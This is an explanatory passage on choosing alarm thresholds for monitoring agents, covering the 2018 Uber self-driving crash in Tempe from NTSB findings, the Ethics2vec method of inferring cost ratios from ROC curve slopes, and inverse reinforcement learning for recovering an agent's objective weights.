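The first figure is probably too optimistic, because faults that are hard to detect also make an upset hard to recognise. If the monitor switches to A only after signs strong enough for C to send an alert, it will still miss the fault that starts the upset when that fault is one of the 9 in 1,000 that only A detects. The switch would help only with later faults, such as the closed valves at Three Mile Island. A monitor that relied on the misleading valve light there might never have switched.

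Rustagi and colleagues measured the effect of assigning states to the wrong context. Their taxi reached its destination in every run when it had the correct map of contexts. When it had to infer the map from ten simulated expert trips, it succeeded in only 63% of runs. The other two robots still succeeded in more than 96% of runs, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

An agent can also allow for its own uncertainty. Wray and Zilberstein gave their car noisy readings of the driver's condition, from which it calculated the probability that the driver was tired. The car used this probability to choose its route, but the order of its objectives stayed fixed. Wray and Zilberstein left changing the order with the probability to later work.

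Lesser and Abate found an error in that version's approximate algorithm. It could evaluate an action's safety using one set of later decisions and its cost using another, although the agent can follow only one. The plan could therefore exceed its slack undetected. They fixed this by using the same later decisions for both objectives and checking the slack again at each stage.

A simpler precaution for a plant is to switch to A before an upset is certain, at the probability given by the earlier formula for alert thresholds. If using C in an upset is 20 times as bad as using A in steady running, the monitor should use A whenever the probability of an upset is above 1/21, or about 5%. To choose the ratio of 20, the plant has to decide how many extra alerts it would accept to avoid a miss, which is the exchange rate that a strict ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

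## The 2018 Tempe crash: suppressing false alarms in a self-driving car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard for things that weren't there.

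The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and video in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

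| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
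| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
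| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before it, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### Why the system did not predict her path

The system predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car.

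Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during tests. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

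### How the one-second delay worked

Uber defined an emergency by two limits on braking. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The second was a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly the deceleration could change, known as jerk. If preventing a collision required the car to exceed either limit, the system followed these steps:

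- For one second it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time but received no alert.
- If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
- If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

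Uber called the first step "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. This was partly a safety concern. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Templeton, 2018) points out that frequent hard braking is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

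Uber may also have wanted a smoother ride. Business Insider, citing employees and documents, reported that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a planned demonstration ride. Templeton accepts that a car can't brake for every uncertain object, and thinks a smoother setting could be acceptable in a prototype with good safety drivers. Uber mentioned only false alarms in its explanation to investigators, but wanting a smoother ride would be a reason to choose the same design.

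The design set numerical limits on sudden braking. Once the system calculated that it couldn't prevent an impact within those limits, it treated an impact at 39 mph the same as a less severe one at 20 mph.

Uber's system could also wait a full second after detecting an emergency before sounding an alert to the operator. This is odd because a needless beep does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so by the earlier formula for alert thresholds, the beep should come at a lower probability of danger. Templeton saw little reason not to alert the driver to a probable but uncertain obstacle. He also suggested that the threshold for hard braking could depend on whether another car is close behind, since a false stop is less dangerous on an empty road.

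### What the operator was doing

Uber relied on the operator, Vasquez, to deal with emergencies. She had to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. But the NTSB found that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

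Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. Police tested the visibility four days later by driving the same car towards an officer with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. That driver was going at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so the test is better evidence of the lighting than of how quickly a driver would have reacted.

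People tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the trip that ended in the crash, the system had asked her to take over only once, more than 19 minutes before impact. She had little to do on most trips, and looking away usually had no consequences.

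Other operators had similar lapses. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes one in Pittsburgh who took a photo with his phone at a red light on his first day alone in the car. Video showed him still typing after the car moved off, which he didn't remember doing. In 2013, Google asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their commutes, but ended the trial within weeks because they typed on their phones and even slept.

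Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It told investigators that the new tablet made the work simple enough for one person and that the change let it test more cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives to put a second operator back in each car.

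Each car had a camera facing the operator, so managers could have checked for phone use, but they rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. With so few checks, they probably missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

### Did the delay cause the death?

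The delay by itself probably changed little. Without it, the system would still have calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, so it would have sounded the alert and started the gradual slowdown one second earlier. Vasquez looked up at about that time anyway, so an earlier alert might have given her only an extra fraction of a second.

The rule against braking hard in an unavoidable collision mattered more. The rough estimates in the table assume that the brakes respond instantly. They are based on the NTSB's speed data, which imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began.

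| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Braking at once within Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, with the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later | 22 to 23 mph |
| Full braking at once, at the 0.92 g that police calculated for this road | Stops just short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so even full braking might not have stopped the car in time. But an impact at 22 mph is much easier to survive than one at 39 mph. The jerk limit therefore mattered as well as the delay, because under that limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum permitted deceleration, longer than the time left.

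An earlier prediction of Herzberg's path would have helped most. When she entered the lane next to the car's, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away. Braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance. That rate is less than half of Uber's limit, so the delay would not have applied.

Uber later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which had improved path prediction and other changes. In that simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. The result supports the same conclusion, although Uber ran the test itself and knew what had gone wrong.

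Volvo's own safety system might also have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.1 seconds later. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above the system's stated limit of 43 mph for pedestrians. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the Volvo either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down considerably.

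Uber had switched this system off while its own software was driving. Fortune (2018) reported after the preliminary investigation that Uber did this to reduce "erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report gives two other reasons: Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The concern about false alarms applied to Uber's own braking, so it doesn't explain why the Volvo system was off.

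At its strongest, the false-alarm explanation is that Uber delayed its software's response because the software could not reliably recognise danger, then relied on a person to make up for it. Removing the delay without improving the software could have caused more needless emergency stops. Uber did remove it after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. That doesn't show whether the old software could have done without the delay, because Uber had made many other changes and was testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed from which a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph.

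### The findings and the changes at Uber

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

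The human-factors site Visual Expert objects that this list leaves out the driving system's own faults, including the delay meant to reduce false alarms. It also argues that blaming Vasquez contradicts the NTSB's analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the report's separate findings cover the poor path prediction, the decision not to brake in unavoidable collisions and the deactivated Volvo system. The second is stronger, since a company that relies on continuous human attention should expect it to lapse, but Vasquez could still have avoided streaming a television show at the wheel.

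Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
- The car no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked hard even if it could only reduce the severity of an impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
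- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on.
- Each car carried two operators. A camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- A separate safety department took over operational safety and training.

The camera adds another alert that can be false, for example when an operator is checking a side street. But a needless chime does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, and the chime can alert an inattentive operator before any danger appears.

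Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates criticised the case for holding the operator accountable but not her employer. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation.

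## Working out an agent's priorities from its alarm threshold

A plant that buys a monitoring agent may not be able to find out what costs the supplier assigned to false alarms and misses, because the supplier may keep the figures secret or may never have written any down. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes a way to infer them from the agent's behaviour. If the agent's alarm threshold is the best one for a particular pair of costs, anyone who accepts the agent implicitly accepts the ratio between them.

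### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Suppose the agent gives every check a score, with higher scores for more suspicious readings, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of faulty moments that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy moments that do. Both rise as the threshold falls. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the average loss per check is:

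loss = F × false-alarm rate × healthy share + M × (1 − detection rate) × faulty share

Lowering the threshold slightly adds some false alarms and catches some more faults. At the best threshold, the added cost exactly equals the saving, since otherwise a small move up or down would reduce the loss. Therefore:

F × healthy share × rise in false-alarm rate = M × faulty share × rise in detection rate

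Dividing one rise by the other gives Bontempi's formula:

slope = (F / M) × (healthy share / faulty share)

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. F/M can be calculated from the curve's slope at the agent's threshold and the base rate. This calculation applies the earlier rule for sending an alert in reverse, working from the threshold back to the costs.

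The formula is not new. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses it to choose a cut-off for a liver test and credits it to Metz. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, had also used it in reverse, to ask what values are implicit in the 5% significance level that many scientists use.

### A plant example

Suppose healthy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and faulty scores with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The slope at threshold τ is then e^(3τ − 4.5). Suppose also that a fault is present at 1 check in 10,000. The table assumes 200 checks per shift, as in the first section.

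| Threshold | Slope | Faults caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per shift | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 50% | 0.135% | 0.27 | 111 |
| 2.27 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 2.3 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 13 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the healthy share divided by the faulty share is 9,999. Dividing that by the agent's threshold of 90 gives about 111, so the agent treats a miss as about 111 times as bad as a false alarm. A plant that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad should therefore reject this agent or lower its threshold to about 1.5.

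The implied trade-off between false alarms and missed faults applies only to small changes in the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly from 3 would add about 111 false alarms for each extra fault caught, while lowering it to 1.5 would add an average of about 1,500 for each extra fault.

The implied priorities depend on the base rate of faults as much as on the threshold. If the plant aged and faults became ten times as common, the same threshold of 3 would imply that a miss was only about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Bontempi gives the example of a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in the centre of Naples, where there are far more people to hit. A driver in Naples who accepts the car's behaviour implicitly puts a lower value on human life than its designers did.

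That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to describe the driver's opinions, because she may not know how the car was tuned or may have no other car to choose. Kaivanto and Steel more carefully define implicit values as those that would justify a threshold if someone held them, whether or not anyone chose the threshold because of them.

The distinction matters for the fault detector at Purdue's research reactor, whose example threshold uses the 5% false-alarm rate conventional in statistics. In the hypothetical plant, that rate would imply that a miss is about 6,500 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody chose that figure.

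### Twenty alarm agents

Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents. Each had a different ratio between the two costs and used the threshold that minimised its average loss. A simulated user collected each agent's inputs, its decisions and the correct answers, then estimated the slope from normal distributions fitted to the scores. The estimates recovered the agents' ratios.

This result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The agents were optimal by design, so the test could not show what happens when a designer picks a poor threshold.

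The paper's formula for the slope of normal scores also leaves out a factor, the standard deviation of healthy scores divided by that of faulty scores. The formula is correct only when the two are equal, as in the plant example. If faulty scores had a standard deviation of 2, the printed formula would still give an implied cost of 111 at a threshold of 3, but the correct figure would be 222.

For the same reason, a user who sees only the alarms can't be sure of the ratio. A detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.135% fit both cases. The user needs the scores behind the alarms, or permission to move the threshold and see how the alarms change.

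Bontempi represents each agent by two numbers, the rates at which detections and false alarms change as the threshold moves. For the plant agent, these rates are about −0.40 and −0.004 at a threshold of 3, and both are about −0.13 at a threshold of 1.5. Multiplying every score and the threshold by 10 would divide both rates by 10 but leave the alarms unchanged. So only the ratio of the two rates is safe to compare between agents that use different scales.

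### Ten driving styles

An agent that controls speed has no single alarm threshold, so Bontempi looks at how each risk would change if the agent went slightly faster. The simulated car has four hours to travel 250 kilometres. Going faster raises the probability of an accident and lowers the probability of arriving late. If the driving style minimises a weighted sum of the two risks, the weighted changes in risk must cancel out over the trip.

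The ten styles ranged from aggressive to careful. The aggressive ones accepted a large increase in accident risk for a small reduction in the risk of being late. The careful ones went faster only where a small increase in accident risk greatly reduced the risk of being late. Bontempi assumed both risk curves, so the percentages don't apply to real roads.

The paper's equation 17, which turns these changes into weights, contains an error. The line before it requires the weighted changes to add up to zero over the whole trip, which gives a ratio of two sums:

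accident weight / lateness weight = −(sum of changes in lateness risk) / (sum of changes in accident risk)

Equation 17 instead divides one change by the other for each hour and then adds the results. Suppose that going 1 km/h faster raises the accident risk by 0.001 in the first hour and 0.004 in the second, and lowers the lateness risk by 0.010 in each. The ratio of the sums is 0.020/0.005 = 4, but Equation 17 gives 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. Even if every hour were identical, Equation 17 would make the ratio four times too large on a four-hour trip. The paper's chart of the ten styles shows each change averaged over time, so dividing one average by the other gives the correct ratio.

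The condition also counts only the immediate change in each risk, so it misses later effects, such as how driving faster in the first hour leaves less distance to cover in the third. A single equation can also determine only one ratio. A plant with five objectives has four ratios to find, so three would remain unknown.

### Is the agent optimal?

A threshold can be ruled out as a mistake if it lies where the ROC curve sags below a straight line between two other points, because it is never the best choice, like policy B in the first section. *Predicting the effect of missense mutations on protein function* excludes such points when it chooses a threshold. Any other threshold on the curve is the best choice for some ratio of costs, so if an engineer typed 3 instead of 1.5, the error would look like a deliberate judgment about false alarms.

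Poor detection can also look like indifference to faults. Suppose a second agent has weaker sensors, so that its scores for faults average 2 instead of 3. With the same cost ratio of 111, its best threshold is 3.25, and it catches only 11% of faults. The first agent catches nearly five times as many, although both have the same priorities.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) had to separate these two explanations when they studied radiologists. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from US veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determined which radiologist read each X-ray. They counted a miss when a patient who had gone home without a pneumonia diagnosis received one within ten days.

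Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer, so Chan and colleagues estimated skill and preferences together. They found that the average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and the middle 80% of radiologists ranged from 5.60 to 7.91. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

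A plant can't easily copy this design, because it would need several agents monitoring comparable equipment and a reliable way to discover the faults each one missed.

### Do the costs add up?

Like the simple alert rule, the formula assumes that all false alarms are equally harmful. An agent that used a threshold of 1.5 in quiet hours and 3 in busy ones would seem to treat a miss as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms in quiet hours but only 111 in busy ones. Its designers may have considered misses equally bad at all hours, and false alarms 90 times as harmful when operators were busy.

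A limit on alarms can also prevent an agent's threshold from reflecting its designers' priorities. Suppose the plant allows an average of no more than 0.27 false alarms per shift. An agent that obeys this limit can't set its threshold below 3, even if its designers consider a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculated ratio of 111 is then only a minimum for how much worse they consider a miss.

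Correct decisions can have costs too. Kaivanto and Steel use figures from a 1991 study of lead poisoning, in which a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, while a false positive cost $168 and a correct negative $63. The threshold depends on the extra cost of each error, which is $1,798 for a miss and $105 for a false positive, a ratio of about 17. Dividing the full cost of a miss by the full cost of a false positive would give about 37. In a plant, even a fault caught in time may require an expensive shutdown, so the formula gives only the additional cost of missing it.

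### Too few faults to measure

An error in the base rate leads directly to an error in the estimate of the agent's priorities. If a plant has recorded 10 faults in 100,000 checks, the true base rate could plausibly be from about half to nearly twice that. A threshold of 3 would then imply that the agent treats one miss as being as bad as about 60 to 230 false alarms.

The curve is also uncertain. With 10 recorded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the average faulty score in the example runs from about 2.4 to 3.6, even if the standard deviation is known exactly. A threshold of 1.5 could therefore mean that the agent treats one miss as being as bad as anywhere from about 4,800 to 31,000 false alarms. *Deep Learning for Gravitational-Wave Data Analysis* warns more generally that when one class is rare or one kind of error is worse than the other, the best threshold lies near an end of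 the curve, where chance affects the results more.

The method is harder to apply in practice than in these examples, because most nuclear plants have no record of ten comparable serious faults. A plant that investigates only its alarms also doesn't know how many faults failed to trigger one. Simulated faults could fill out the curve, but they can't provide the base rate, and their scores may differ from those of real faults.

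Even plenty of data would not always give an exact answer. In *Label leakage unmasked*, an analysis of autism screening models, a threshold of 0.02 was best whether a miss was weighted 10 or 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Someone who saw only that threshold could not tell which weighting was used.

### Inferring weights from a series of decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from a series of its decisions, so it can take later effects into account. A typical method starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares the resulting total for each objective with the real agent's total, and adjusts the weights until the totals match.

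In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tested a version with several objectives. In a firefighting simulation with two objectives, professionalism and proximity, the method recovered the weights the agents gave these objectives to within 0.002. It learned from the agents' exact policies, which a user with limited observations would not have.

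The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and drivers who cared about fuel, comfort and travel time. The method reproduced every driver's routes perfectly but often got the weights wrong:

| Objective | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel use | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Travel time | 0.67 | 0.447 |

This driver did not care about fuel. But fast roads tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of routes, the learned weights gave the same preference as the true weights 95% of the time. The other 5% could matter if roadworks forced the driver to choose between routes that were not in the observed data.

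The same difficulty arises with money and time at nuclear plants, since a shutdown uses up both. Separating their weights would require observing choices that use more of one and less of the other. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study a method that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of options, which could include such choices. They show theoretically that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to one over the square of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

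Some agents also obey hard limits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method that tries to learn both the limits all agents share and the weight each agent gives to its goals. The test used 20 unlabelled paths across a small grid, half from a traveller who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks, neither of whom could cross water. The method learned both preferences and identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because none of the paths crossed them. Over 50 repetitions, about 87% of the squares it marked were actually forbidden.

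Plant records contain many such gaps. If operators never ran a pump at a certain speed, that speed may have been dangerous, or they may never have needed it. The method also requires the number of types of expert who produced the records as an input, which staff at a plant with dozens of operators would not know.

More data can't remove every ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't reveal a reward that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, because such a reward never changes the best action. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that if the model leaves out something that affected the decisions, the learned reward can reflect the agent's beliefs and the limits it faced. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the emergency water flow because they believed the cooling loop was too full. A program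 that used the true water level, and modelled the operators as knowing it, would infer that they cared little about keeping the core covered.
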